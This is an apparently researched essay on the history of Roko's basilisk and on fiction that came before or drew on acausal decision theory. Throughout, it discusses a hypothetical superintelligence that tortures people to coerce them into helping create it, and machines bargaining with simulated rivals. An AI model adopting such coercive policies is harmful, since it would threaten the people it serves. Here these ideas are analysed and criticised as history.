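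Yudkowsky's 2014 account is a recollection written after four years of ridicule, so it needs checking against what he wrote at the time. Much of it matches his 2010 reply, which already included the policy of ignoring blackmail and the doubt that anyone knew enough to be at risk. But the reply did not say that Roko was wrong about CEV, and it accused him of potentially giving superintelligences a greater motive "to do extremely evil things". In the notice that replaced the post, Yudkowsky wrote that the issues Roko had discussed were "hopefully" not true. This suggests that he was less certain in 2010 than he later remembered, though he seems to have been uncertain about threats of this general kind rather than convinced by Roko's version.

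In 2014 he wrote that, as far as he knew, the basilisk "does not work", and that he was keeping some further objections to himself in case explaining them helped someone to repair the argument. The case against Roko's version doesn't depend on those unpublished objections. For a variant to work, the victim would have to be able to predict the blackmailer in detail and have no policy of ignoring threats.

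## How did a deleted forum post become famous?

Most people who answered Roko in July 2010 thought he was wrong, and several explained why in the comments under his post. Yudkowsky deleted their explanations along with the post. For the next five years, people who wanted to understand the argument mostly had to rely on outsiders, many of whom assumed LessWrong had hidden it because its users believed it.

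### The ban

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky removed the post and the whole discussion within four hours. In the notice he left in their place, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that he would ban any further comments on the topic. He also warned, "With sufficient time, effort, knowledge, and stupidity it is possible to hurt people. Don't."

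Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, didn't name the topic, so newcomers could see that something had alarmed him but not what. RationalWiki's editors point out that LessWrong users often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, which other users voted down and ignored. Roko's post might have been ignored too if Yudkowsky had reacted less strongly.

Roko deleted the rest of his posts and comments and left. He came back briefly in December 2010 and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, or even seen the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism. That month another user, angry about the deletions, threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make the end of the world very slightly more likely. This was ordinary blackmail, communicated directly to its target. Yudkowsky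 didn't give in, which is also what he had recommended doing about acausal blackmail.

Users kept alluding to the post without describing it, and moderators occasionally deleted comments in bulk, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". RationalWiki's editors say the deleted discussions were mostly counterarguments. If so, a ban meant to protect anxious readers also hid the reasons they didn't need to worry.

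The post distressed at least one person. In *Open Thread, February 15-28, 2013* (2013), a LessWrong user asked whether the site had any way of helping people with mental health problems brought on by "the forbidden Roko post", and added that they didn't know whom to turn to. Another user replied that they hadn't been there for the post and had only a general idea of what it said. They had once become depressed about the second law of thermodynamics, and could offer only general advice about fears of an unlikely or very distant future.

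### How outsiders came to explain it

At first people called it "the Forbidden Post". The present name dates from 13 February 2011, when a user called cousin_it wrote "Roko's basilisk" in a comment on the draft of a book about ethics and superintelligence. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and a commenter on the original post had already compared Roko's idea to the deadly image in David Langford's story "BLIT". The name implies that the idea is dangerous to know about, but conveys nothing about decision theory.

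By then, RationalWiki's article on LessWrong already had a paragraph about the affair, which an editor had added a few months after the deletion. The Alignment Forum's copy of LessWrong's own page on the basilisk quotes it. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to keep everyone sane, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's angry reply. LessWrong's writers were not sure who the editor was. They first named David Gerard, a RationalWiki system administrator, and later changed this to "an anonymous editor", according to the edit history of their *Roko's basilisk* page.

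Although RationalWiki made fun of LessWrong, distressed LessWrong readers had been emailing its editors for help, so the paragraph eventually became a separate article. The editor who started it said that answering people individually "doesn't scale" and that no more emails had come since. The article gave readers a long list of objections to the basilisk and advice on finding a therapist. RationalWiki also kept a copy of the deleted post.

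The press was slower to take an interest. In July 2012 the New York website BetaBeat published an article about the city's futurists, some of whom still avoided mentioning the basilisk aloud, according to RationalWiki's editors. They also say that Google searches for the name rose sharply only late that year.

On 23 February 2013 Charles Stross published a blog post called "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU", which contained his objection about Hitler's great-great-grandmother. It also contained a definition of the basilisk that matches, almost word for word, the opening of RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which another blogger copied that same day. A weblog called Sore Eyes took the definition from Stross two days later. On 27 February a commenter who had found it there passed it on in *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* (2013), a discussion on the community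 weblog MetaFilter.

The definition had therefore passed through at least three other sites in four days, none of them LessWrong. The test of route requires a documented path of this kind, which also shows that the idea reached a science fiction novelist from a forum through a hostile wiki. RationalWiki's editors remarked that even science fiction writers had trouble believing that nobody had made the story up.

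In June 2014 another MetaFilter user published a post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, based on RationalWiki's account of people's distress. On 17 July, *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which gave the basilisk its largest audience so far.

Auerbach understood that the threat depends on decision theory. He wrote that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who had committed themselves to timeless decision theory and accepted several other premises, and that "at least some of the LessWrong members" did. He also quoted a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". LessWrong's page states that neither Auerbach nor anyone else who made this claim about members had cited any evidence except the forum's moderation, though it acknowledges that the ban made evidence hard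 to collect. Auerbach did not mention RationalWiki's article, and its editor complained about the omission.

LessWrong users had mixed feelings about the publicity. In *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, one user wondered whether the deletion might have worked as a recruiting tactic, because if enough places report that you are crazy, anyone who doesn't believe everything they read "will be pleasantly surprised". That November, the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk. In *Todays xkcd*, a user pointed out that people who looked it up would find RationalWiki first, and suggested a page on what LessWrong's members "actually think".

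In October 2015, LessWrong added a page about Roko's basilisk and lifted its ban on discussing the idea, which had lasted a little over five years. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, introduced the page with a post about common misconceptions. Moderators could still delete particularly low-quality discussions.

### Was the ban responsible?

People usually attribute the basilisk's fame to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

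One LessWrong user objected in 2015 that people hear about censorship only when it fails. Moderators of a technology forum on Reddit, for instance, had used a program to remove every post about Tesla for more than a year before anybody noticed. A moderator can suppress something by removing it quietly before many people have read it. Yudkowsky instead removed a post that many users had seen, shouted at its author in capital letters and left a notice in its place.

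The ban cannot be the whole explanation, since the name attracted few searches for more than two years. The argument also has an advantage over other ideas in decision theory, such as counterfactual mugging, because people can pass it on as a joke at the listener's expense. The day before Stross's post, someone complained to him on Twitter that he had spread "a grown up version of The Game", a game you lose by thinking about it. This person had then retweeted it so that their friends would lose too. The MetaFilter post of June 2014 likewise warned readers that they might now be in danger.

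Bensinger's readers also discussed whether Yudkowsky had planned the episode as publicity. Bensinger thought this unlikely, because successful secret plots are rare and people often make bad decisions when they are angry and in a hurry. One reader pointed out that LessWrong carried no advertising and that Yudkowsky had made himself look foolish.

### How the conclusion was reversed

Roko didn't want people to build an AI like this, but in the version most people know, he tells them to help build it before it is too late.

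Bensinger explained the difference with a point of logic. Someone who accepts that this AI would punish those who gave too little can still argue in either direction:

- Roko's version: If people build this AI, it will torture many of its supporters. That would be terrible, so they should not build it.
- The popular version: If people build this AI, it will torture those who didn't help. They are going to build it, so you should help.

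The popular version needs the extra premise that the AI will exist whatever anyone does. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* supplies it by calling the superintelligence "hypothetical, but inevitable". If you can't prevent the AI, all you can do is try to please it. But this premise also weakens the threat, because threatening people could only make an inevitable AI arrive sooner. If its arrival date were fixed too, it would gain nothing from the threat.

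By 2015 the popular version was widespread. Bensinger quoted the website Outer Places, which attributed to Roko the claim that "we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI", and Business Insider, which told readers they had "better help the robots". The commenter who passed on the definition in February 2013 had already joked that everyone should work towards the AI in case the basilisk noticed them slacking.

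Bensinger blamed RationalWiki, which then introduced the basilisk as "an argument used" to persuade people of certain beliefs about AI, or even to get donations. He said nobody had ever cited an example of this, and other sites had repeated the claim. He thought the mistake mattered because it made an embarrassing post on Yudkowsky's forum look like an attempt to extort money. RationalWiki's editors later reworded the introduction. In a 2021 copy, they no longer say that anyone used the argument this way, though they still say it suggests that people should give money.

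Bensinger was writing from inside the community and wanted to correct its reputation, while RationalWiki's editors are hostile to it and enjoy the story. Despite these opposing biases, both quote the comment in which Roko says he wants to replace CEV, so there is little reason to doubt the admission.

RationalWiki's editors had some excuse for the misreading. Roko spent much of his post explaining how to satisfy the AI with a lottery ticket, and he mentioned that people could give more money to escape punishment. Bensinger grants that the argument was dense and continued into the comments. Roko stated his opposition to CEV most clearly in those comments, which Yudkowsky had deleted along with the post.

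The reversal is useful for tracing influence. If a character in a later story helps to build an AI because it is inevitable and will punish those who don't help, the writer probably learned of the basilisk from a retelling rather than from Roko. But the writer could also have reversed the argument independently.

### How many people did it trouble?

Roko had mentioned one person's nightmares, and Yudkowsky's notice said that the post had harmed some readers. RationalWiki's editors had emails from affected readers and also reported that some LessWrong users were trying to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them. In December 2013 Michael Anissimov, the Institute's former advocacy director, wrote, "People are being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously."

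Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. The LessWrong user Gwern reported that "only a few" members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and found it funny that outsiders were so sure who believed in it without knowing any believers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it".

The only figures come from the LessWrong Diaspora Survey of 2016, which asked, "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" RationalWiki's editors give the answers:

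| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| Yes, but as someone who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| No | 1,275 | 79.4% |

Of the 1,606 people who answered, 331, or about one in five, had felt some anxiety about the basilisk. RationalWiki's editors admit that the respondents selected themselves, but take the result as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern". The question asked whether people had *ever* felt anxious, so someone who worried for one evening in 2010 and never again should have answered yes.

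The survey also had no question about whether respondents thought the argument was sound. People can be frightened by something they don't believe, and RationalWiki's article includes advice for readers who know the basilisk is "rubbish" but are still anxious about it. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because people the idea had upset might have been especially keen to answer or, like Roko, might have left. By 2016 many respondents had presumably heard of the basilisk from *Slate* or RationalWiki, so we can't tell from the figures how many people the original post disturbed.

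The evidence is consistent with a few people having been seriously distressed and more having felt uneasy at some point. It doesn't support the claim that LessWrong's users generally believed in the basilisk.

### Is it a religious idea?

Many readers noticed that an all-powerful being that punishes people after death sounds like God. RationalWiki's editors advise readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". In *dude you broke the future* (2018), Stross says if you read the AI singularity as a story and notice how often a miracle advances the plot, you find its believers have "reinvented Christianity". He traces transhumanism to the Russian theologian Nikolai Fyodorov, through Fyodorov's disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation.

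The anthropologist Beth Singler argues in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), published in the journal *Implicit Religion*, that the basilisk draws on older kinds of religious argument. She also argues that expecting the singularity to be a being with purposes of its own is an example of implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form even though the people who hold it may not think of themselves as religious. She finds this significant because many people consider AI a secular field, and because the communities she studied contrast their own rationality with religion and look down on "Goddists".

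If "debt" means that the argument is structured like a religious one, Singler is plainly right, and the comparison with Pascal's wager is the best evidence. It is harder to show that Roko took the idea from religion, because none of his known sources was religious. He may have absorbed the idea of hell from the culture around him, as almost everyone does, but that influence is too general to explain the unusual parts of his argument.

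One of those parts has a close religious parallel. RationalWiki points out that many Christian and Islamic theologians have thought that God will save people who never hear of the true faith, or give them a chance to accept it later, while those who hear of it and reject it go to hell. Roko's AI also spares people who never thought about it, but only because its threat could not have influenced them. The theologians' reason is instead that people who have heard the truth deserve blame for rejecting it.

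This difference tends to disappear in retellings. The July 2026 blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* described the basilisk as a being that punishes you forever "for making it angry" and concluded that it was just a vengeful God. That is true of the post's version of the story, but an AI that punishes people out of anger fails the test of mechanism.

### Ziz LaSota

In 2025 the basilisk was in the news again in connection with the Zizians, a small group named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been involved with the rationalist community around LessWrong. Authorities have accused people linked to the Zizians of violent crimes. *The New York Times* reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she "persisted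 in trying to save the world".

LaSota feared hostile AIs that would punish someone for trying to save the world, whereas Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people for doing too little to bring it about. The two threats create opposite incentives, like the rival gods in the objection to Pascal's wager. LaSota's version is closer to the variants that Yudkowsky said had worried him in 2010.

The quotation shows that an idea of this kind frightened LaSota, but not that it led anyone to commit a crime. One person's fear also can't explain what several others may have done. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, offered the newspaper a broader explanation, which could apply even to people who had never heard of Roko. She said the "all-or-nothing" belief that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody was already partway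 to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

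## Did any earlier story contain the same ideas?

If the theory came before the fiction, there should be no story from before 2010 in which one party bargains with another, or threatens it, purely by prediction. Readers have suggested several possible precedents, most of them about cruel machines, deadly ideas or artificial hells.

A theorist can borrow a name, an image or a mechanism from a story. "Metaverse" is a borrowed name. An image is a memorable situation, such as a computer that keeps people alive to torment them. A mechanism is the reasoning itself. In the basilisk's case, an AI adopts a policy of punishment because people who lived before it will have predicted that policy. The claim that theory came first would be false only if theorists had borrowed the mechanism from a story.

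### Ellison's vengeful computer

Harlan Ellison published "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in 1967, two years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In the story, a supercomputer called AM, which grew out of machines built to fight a world war, has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive for 109 years to torture. When the narrator helps the other four die, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself.

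The image is very close to the one most people have of the basilisk, but AM's motive is almost the opposite. AM hates humans for giving it a mind and leaving it trapped, so it punishes them for building it, whereas Roko's AI punishes people for not doing enough to build it. The story also fails the test of mechanism, because there is nothing AM wanted people to do that the torture could have encouraged. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* lists AM, HAL and Skynet as examples of the malicious machines Roko was not writing about.

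### Where the word "basilisk" came from

David Langford's "BLIT" has a documented connection with Roko's basilisk. It appeared in the September/October 1988 issue of *Interzone*, according to Ansible's list of Langford's stories. In the story, a terrorist called Robbo stencils an image known as the Parrot on walls. Anyone who sees it clearly dies, so he wears goggles that distort his vision. The police catch him, and he expects only a fine for graffiti. But in his cell he can't stop his mind from piecing the Parrot together from the distorted glimpses he remembers, and it kills him.

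According to RationalWiki, LessWrong user jimrandomh pointed out the similarity in a comment on Roko's original post. The ending of "BLIT" also happens to fit Yudkowsky's warning against thinking about blackmailers "in sufficient detail", because Robbo dies once he has imagined the Parrot in enough detail.

The Parrot has no goals, though, and makes no demands. In Langford's later story "Different Kinds of Darkness" (reprinted in Lightspeed), a teacher says the inventor of these images asked himself, "What if there are problems that crash the human brain?" Such an image affects anyone who sees it, including people who have never heard of it, while Roko's AI could only influence people who understood the threat and might give in to it. Langford therefore supplied the name and the idea of a fatal thought, but no part of the mechanism.

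LessWrong users could have learned the word "basilisk" without reading Langford. It appears in "BLIT" only in a document's secrecy marking, and other novelists used it more prominently. Langford recalls in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* that a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) tries to scare off eavesdroppers by threatening to display the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". Charles Stross included "Langford fractals" in *Accelerando* (2005), eight years before he helped spread Roko's idea with a blog post.

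Deadly information is a much older theme than "BLIT". SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks* includes an 1889 Ambrose Bierce tale about a story that kills its readers. Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969) has a closer parallel, an alien transmission that begins as a lesson in symbolic logic and then destroys any mind intelligent enough to follow it. Roko also thought that understanding his argument put people in more danger. But the transmission in *Macroscope* does the damage by itself, without anyone having to predict what anyone else will do.

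Langford told Liptak, in *Author Spotlight*, that his idea came from reading Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter compares the effect of Gödel's theorem on mathematics to a record whose vibrations destroy the machine that plays it, and this made Langford wonder whether there were images that human vision couldn't process. Hofstadter later came up with superrationality, so both the basilisk's name and part of its reasoning can be traced to him. The two influences are otherwise unrelated, since Gödel's theorem has nothing to do with how to play the prisoner's dilemma.

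### Rivals who predict each other

RationalWiki's editors say many LessWrong regulars enjoyed manga and anime in which characters work out what their opponents expect them to do. They add that the duel between Light and L in *Death Note*, a manga that began in 2003, "may have suggested acausal trade as seeming a reasonable idea". Light is a student with a notebook that kills anyone whose name he writes in it, and L is the detective trying to identify him. Each simulates the other, including the other's simulation of him.

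Light and L predict each other, as partners in an acausal trade do, but they meet, talk and watch each other's reactions, so they have plenty of ordinary evidence. They are also enemies with nothing to trade. Such partners do better the more accurately each predicts the other, whereas Light needs L to predict him wrongly, because a correct prediction would lead to his arrest.

In 1983, twenty years before *Death Note*, Hofstadter described players who reason about one another's reasoning. The manga may have made this kind of thinking more appealing or familiar to some LessWrong users, but RationalWiki's suggestion that it influenced the theory is speculative.

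### Egan and the modern Pascal's wager

*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) is a more serious candidate because Roko knew the story and recommended it to other LessWrong users, one of whom worried that he was giving away the plot. He probably recommended it before writing his own post, since he left the site soon after that post.

Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, has an extraordinarily fast processor and wants to evolve a conscious AI inside it. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, a leading AI researcher, who objects that evolution works through failure and death. Daniel tells her that if he doesn't do it, somebody worse will, and that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. Julie jokes about a new form of Pascal's wager, in which people flatter every transhumanist they can find because one of them might become God. She suggests he also be kind to every chatbot, in case it turns out to be the deity's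 uncle.

Daniel goes ahead without her. He kills ten million crab-like creatures at once to make room for the cleverest few thousand, and lets hundreds of millions of tribes starve, hoping hunger will teach the survivors to plan. When the creatures begin to talk about grief, he makes them immortal but stops them from having children. He reveals himself to one of them and asks for help becoming a god, saying, "I gave you life. How can you refuse me?" The creatures escape into a new universe, taking their hardware with them, and leave him with burns to 60% of his body.

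Julie's joke appeared 27 months before Roko's post. It already contains the comparison with Pascal's wager and the idea of people trying to please a superhuman being before it has any power. But the transhumanists in her joke are already alive, so they can notice who flatters them and remember it later. This is ordinary flattery with an unusually large possible reward. Nothing in the joke suggests that the future god would reward flatterers *because* they had foreseen that it would.

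Daniel's reasoning is closer to the popular version of the basilisk than to Roko's. He treats powerful AI as inevitable and concludes that he had better be the one to build it. Julie asks how the existence of his project would stop anyone else from building theirs, and he has no good answer.

*Crystal Nights* was published before Roko's post, and he seems to have read it early enough for it to influence him. It may have influenced how he imagined relations between creators and powerful minds. But the story doesn't explain why an AI would punish people for something they had already done, so he could not have learned that from it.

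### A creator who considers hell

Stanisław Lem's "Non Serviam" (1971) comes closer in one respect. It is a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who has created conscious beings inside a computer and never speaks to them. They argue about whether they have a creator and what he could fairly expect of them. One reasons that a just creator would not punish creatures for doubting him when he had left them uncertain. Dobb admits that he could attach an afterlife to the machine, reward the believers and torment the rest, but he thinks that would be vile.

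Lem's creatures have to infer the policy of a being they cannot observe, as the parties do in an acausal trade. But Dobb rejects punishment because it would be wrong, not to influence the creatures through their predictions of his policy. Yudkowsky similarly said later that a friendly AI would not torture anyone.

Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted "Non Serviam" in *The Mind's I* (1981). The anthology also contains the Zuboff tale that Yudkowsky listed among his references, and Christopher Cherniak's story about a riddle that puts people into a coma, which SF Encyclopedia counts as an early basilisk. Yudkowsky therefore probably had access to a story about punishing simulated unbelievers long before 2010. However, there is no known evidence that Roko, who proposed the basilisk, had read Lem's story.

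### Banks's simulated hells

Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* includes punishment meant to influence people who have not yet suffered it. Several civilizations copy the minds of their dead into simulated Hells. Defenders of the Hells say that fear of them makes the living behave better. Their opponents are fighting a mostly simulated war to shut the Hells down.

The authorities in the novel have much the same motive as Roko's AI. They torture copies of people so that the expectation of torture will change what others do. But the living learn about the Hells through ordinary communication, so this is a conventional threat.

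The published novel could not have influenced Roko's post, because it came out about three months later, in October 2010. Banks is also very unlikely to have taken the idea from Roko, because he would normally have finished the book by July. The two seem to have thought of torturing simulated people as a deterrent independently, within months of each other. This suggests that the idea came easily to anyone who knew about both hell and computer simulation, so finding it in a story is weak evidence that a theorist borrowed it.

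| Story | Year | Can the parties communicate or observe each other? | Who acts on a prediction of the other's policy? | Does anyone adopt a policy because others will predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | 1967 | Yes | Nobody | No |
| "Non Serviam" | 1971 | Only the creator can observe | The creatures try to infer it | No |
| "BLIT" | 1988 | The image is not an agent | Nobody | No |
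| *Death Note* | 2003 | Yes | Both rivals | Each hopes the other will predict wrongly |
| Egan's *Crystal Nights* (Julie's joke) | 2008 | Yes | The flatterer | No |
| *Surface Detail* | 2010, after Roko's post | Yes | The living | Yes |

### Is there an earlier story about Newcomb's problem?

No known fiction about Newcomb's problem predates 1969, and no known story about a bargain that depends on prediction alone predates the forum posts. An obscure story might still contain all the same ideas.

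Some earlier stories come close. In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), the head of a police unit learns that its psychics have predicted he will commit a murder. He can respond to the prediction because he has seen it, whereas in Newcomb's problem you have to choose without knowing what the predictor expected. In Ted Chiang's "What's Expected of Us" (2005), a gadget called a Predictor flashes one second before you press its button. It works by sending a signal back in time, so the link is causal, and it doesn't offer anyone a bargain. Both stories are about what happens to people who find out what they are going to do.

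No earlier story turned up, but one may still exist. SF Encyclopedia's article is a catalogue of harmful images and texts, so a story about prediction could easily be missing from it. Such a story would also be hard to search for, because a writer in 1955 would not have used the words "acausal" or "Newcomb". Anyone who finds one will still need to show that Nozick, Hofstadter, Dai or Roko had read it.

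The theorists' aims are better evidence. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* describes Roko's post as an attempt to use Yudkowsky's decision theory to argue against his proposed goal for an AI. Both the theory and the goal were already in writing, and Armstrong had published the baron's blackmail four months earlier, so Roko didn't need to take the AI's reason for punishing people from a story.

### Were the theorists writing fiction themselves?

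A critic could object that asking whether theory or fiction came first makes little sense, because the theorists were already telling stories. In his 1969 paper, Nozick suggested that one might tell "a science-fiction story" in which the predictor is a friendly being from another planet with advanced technology. He also wrote philosophical short stories. In Yudkowsky's 2008 description of the problem, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that sets down its boxes and flies away. Nesov also used Omega for his coin toss.

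The theorists and their readers also knew a lot of science fiction. Yudkowsky could argue about the injuries of a Vernor Vinge character, Roko recommended Egan, and jimrandomh recognized Langford's Parrot. RationalWiki's editors trace the view that a copy of you is really you to discussions of duplicated minds in the 1990s on the Extropians mailing list, which Yudkowsky frequented. Egan published *Permutation City*, a novel about people who run as software, in the same decade. Novels like that may have made this view feel natural.

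The editors also suggest that the basilisk might have started in the AI-box experiment, a role-playing exercise in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. If so, somebody may have invented the threat while improvising a character. Roko's former roommate said instead that the post drew on garbled research from Oxford.

The idea that a warning can expose people to the punishment it describes is much older than LessWrong, and it has a stronger precedent in religion than in science fiction. In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), Annie Dillard tells of an Arctic hunter who asks a missionary whether he would go to hell if he did not know about God and sin. The missionary says no, and the hunter asks why the missionary told him. Some of Roko's readers made the same complaint about his post. People who feared his argument treated it as an information hazard, the philosopher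 Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information.

Defenders of the theorists can reply that a thought experiment's argument doesn't depend on its characters or setting. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon sorting molecules, but nobody concludes that thermodynamics came from demonology. Similarly, Newcomb's problem still works with a perceptive acquaintance in place of Omega, and the prisoner's dilemma still works with two copies of a program in place of two people.

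This reply works well for Newcomb's problem and superrationality, but less well for the basilisk. Anyone posing a thought experiment can stipulate that the predictor is accurate, just as a novelist can stipulate that a spaceship travels faster than light, and readers accept it to see what follows. Roko was making a claim about the real world, where somebody has to show that such accurate predictions are possible. He also needed humans to predict a superintelligence, whereas Omega is a superintelligence that predicts humans. People who had spent a year reasoning about Omega may have found it easier to overlook this reversal.

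## How did writers who knew the theory put it into fiction?

No known story from before 2010 contains the whole mechanism of an acausal trade or threat. After that, people who took part in the LessWrong discussions began to write such stories. Their sources are easy to trace because the writers used the theorists' vocabulary, and one of the writers was a theorist.

### Harry Potter and the prisoner's dilemma

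Yudkowsky published his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, a chapter at a time, between 2010 and 2015. In a note at the start of Chapter 33, he warns that the decision theory in it "is not the academically dominant one". He based it on timeless decision theory, which he describes as the work of Gary Drescher, Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and himself. He had listed the theory's ingredients on LessWrong in 2009, the year before the novel began.

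In the chapter, Harry, Draco Malfoy and Hermione Granger each command an army of 24 pupils, and Hermione is ahead on points. Harry and Draco can win only by joining forces against her and fighting each other afterwards, but whoever betrays the other early will have an advantage. Harry calls this a "true Prisoner's Dilemma". Yudkowsky had already written a forum post called *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which the other player is a machine that wants paperclips and cares as little about human deaths as we do about paperclips.

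Harry has already taught Draco the game using prison sentences. Two prisoners who stay silent serve two years each, and two who testify against each other serve three. If only one testifies, he serves one year and the other serves four. Draco objects that the Dark Lord would kill a traitor, and that two copies of Draco would not want to hurt each other. Harry agrees that fear, affection, honor and reputation can all make people cooperate. To exclude these motives, he imagines two identical, completely selfish copies of their classmate Pansy Parkinson. Any reason one Pansy finds for testifying will also convince the other, so she is choosing between two years and three. Harry mentions that "someone named Douglas Hofstadter" agrees with him.

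The lesson fails when Harry and Draco need it. Draco realizes that Harry would want him to believe cooperation is rational whether or not it is. Harry replies that he never recommended cooperating automatically. He says you should choose as if you were deciding for everyone similar enough to do the same thing for the same reasons, and as if your choice also determined what anyone who knows you well predicts you will do.

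In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had told readers to choose as though they controlled the output of an abstract computation. Harry talks about similar people instead, which is easier to follow but doesn't specify how similar they have to be. If *c* is the chance that the other prisoner makes the same choice as you, your average sentence is 4 − 2*c* years if you stay silent and 1 + 2*c* years if you testify, so staying silent is better only if *c* is above 75%.

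Harry asks whether he and Draco are similar enough, or know each other well enough, for this to work. Draco, who has had to strain to understand half of the explanation, decides the answer is obviously no but says "Yes". Harry sounds disappointed and suggests they think of something else.

Harry and Draco solve the problem by changing the incentives. Normally, a soldier who shoots an enemy earns two points for their own general, so each army would be tempted to shoot enemies before the other could. But soldiers can switch sides by shouting an army's name, and Hermione's army, Sunshine, loses a point whenever someone fighting for Sunshine shoots one of its original members. So Harry's and Draco's soldiers all shout "For Sunshine!" and attack her army. Every hit helps both boys equally, and if anyone shoots an ally for points, everyone will hear a different gong.

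Yudkowsky claimed that his theory leads to mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In his novel, two clever boys who have discussed the theory at length still need shared incentives and a way to catch cheats. The chapter is a fairly honest test of the idea, since Yudkowsky could have had Draco, one of the boys, understand the theory and cooperate.

### Did the chapter teach the theory?

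In *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, the LessWrong user gwern (2012) shared a transcription of three of Hofstadter's essays and called them possibly the main inspiration for Yudkowsky's ideas about cooperation. One commenter wrote that they finally understood the "logic" of chapter 33 after reading the essays. Another called the first essay by far the best introduction to this kind of reasoning they had read.

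A third commenter thought Hofstadter and Yudkowsky differed partly in literary genre. Hofstadter wrote about nuclear war and pollution, while Yudkowsky wrote about paperclip machines and baby-eating aliens, which could mislead newcomers into thinking the reasoning applies only to exotic dangers. But the commenter also saw an advantage in writing about aliens, because nobody can avoid the problem by saying that everyone shares the same values deep down.

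Others doubted that real people are similar enough. A commenter called orthonormal said that in Hofstadter's original game, they would first estimate how many of the twenty players reasoned about each other in this way, and then choose on behalf of that group alone. Harry's rule amounts to the same thing, and Hofstadter's payoffs show how large the group must be. Suppose *k* players, including you, decide alike. Of the others, *m* cooperate for reasons of their own and the rest defect. Each member of your group gets:

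- 3(*k* − 1) + 3*m* dollars if the group cooperates
- 19 + 4*m* dollars if it defects

The group needs at least eight members to gain by cooperating if nobody outside it cooperates, and at least ten if six outsiders do. Orthonormal thought defecting had been the right choice in 1983, because none of Hofstadter's friends reasoned this way. Oesterheld disagreed. He argued that when someone has just thought of the argument, their own choice is strong evidence of what the others will do, because they have no other evidence.

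### A bargain between two machines

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who also wrote for LessWrong, built a short story around an acausal bargain. When he published it on his blog as *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), he said he had written it about five years earlier for a website that had since gone down. That dates the story to about 2012. The terms "acausal trade" and "acausal blackmail" were already in use on LessWrong two years earlier.

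In Alexander's story, a machine called 9-tsiak wakes up near the center of a galaxy more than two billion years ago, with the goal of maximizing a variable called A. Within milliseconds it works out that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence in a universe 12.8 billion years old. Any older one would have an unbeatable lead and would probably destroy it. The first step in an acausal trade is this kind of inference, that a partner exists, made without having observed one. Alexander makes the inference look almost certain, but a commenter pointed out that a machine is more likely to be older than any rival it meets when the universe is younger, so a very early machine would have less reason to bargain.

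In the second step, 9-tsiak has to predict the other machine's policy, so it simulates the entity it most fears, which calls itself Older Brother, and negotiates with it. Alexander assumes knowledge here that a real agent would lack. 9-tsiak has never observed another superintelligence and admits that it is talking to a "generic model". Older Brother would have been spiteful if 9-tsiak had assumed that older machines were, so 9-tsiak can learn from the conversation only what follows from its own assumptions.

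The agents in LessWrong's entry on acausal trade can spread their favors over many possible partners, but 9-tsiak simulates only one and treats that partner's answers as representative.

9-tsiak begins by threatening to build terrible weapons and ruin a region of space by Older Brother's standards unless it gets good terms. Older Brother responds by proposing a trade. It is the oldest machine, but it couldn't have known this when it woke up, so it also spent its first milliseconds planning a surrender. It asks 9-tsiak to imagine two civilizations a thousand light-years apart, each of which may have built a superintelligence that the other hasn't yet heard about. Each machine could commit to protecting the other's values if it turned out to be the stronger. They might even perform a "values handshake", in which both adopt the average of their values.

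9-tsiak agrees to compromise with any superintelligence that has made the same commitment. This is the third step, because each machine chooses its policy expecting the other to predict it. The brothers expect to meet eventually, so the trade is not what Armstrong called "fully" acausal, but they commit before exchanging any messages.

Whether the commitment benefits the machines depends on what they value. Suppose each machine has a 50% chance of being the stronger, and the whole disputed space is worth 1 to whichever gets it.

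| How the machine values space | Winner takes all | Even split agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Every star is worth the same | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each extra star is worth less (value is the square root of the share) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
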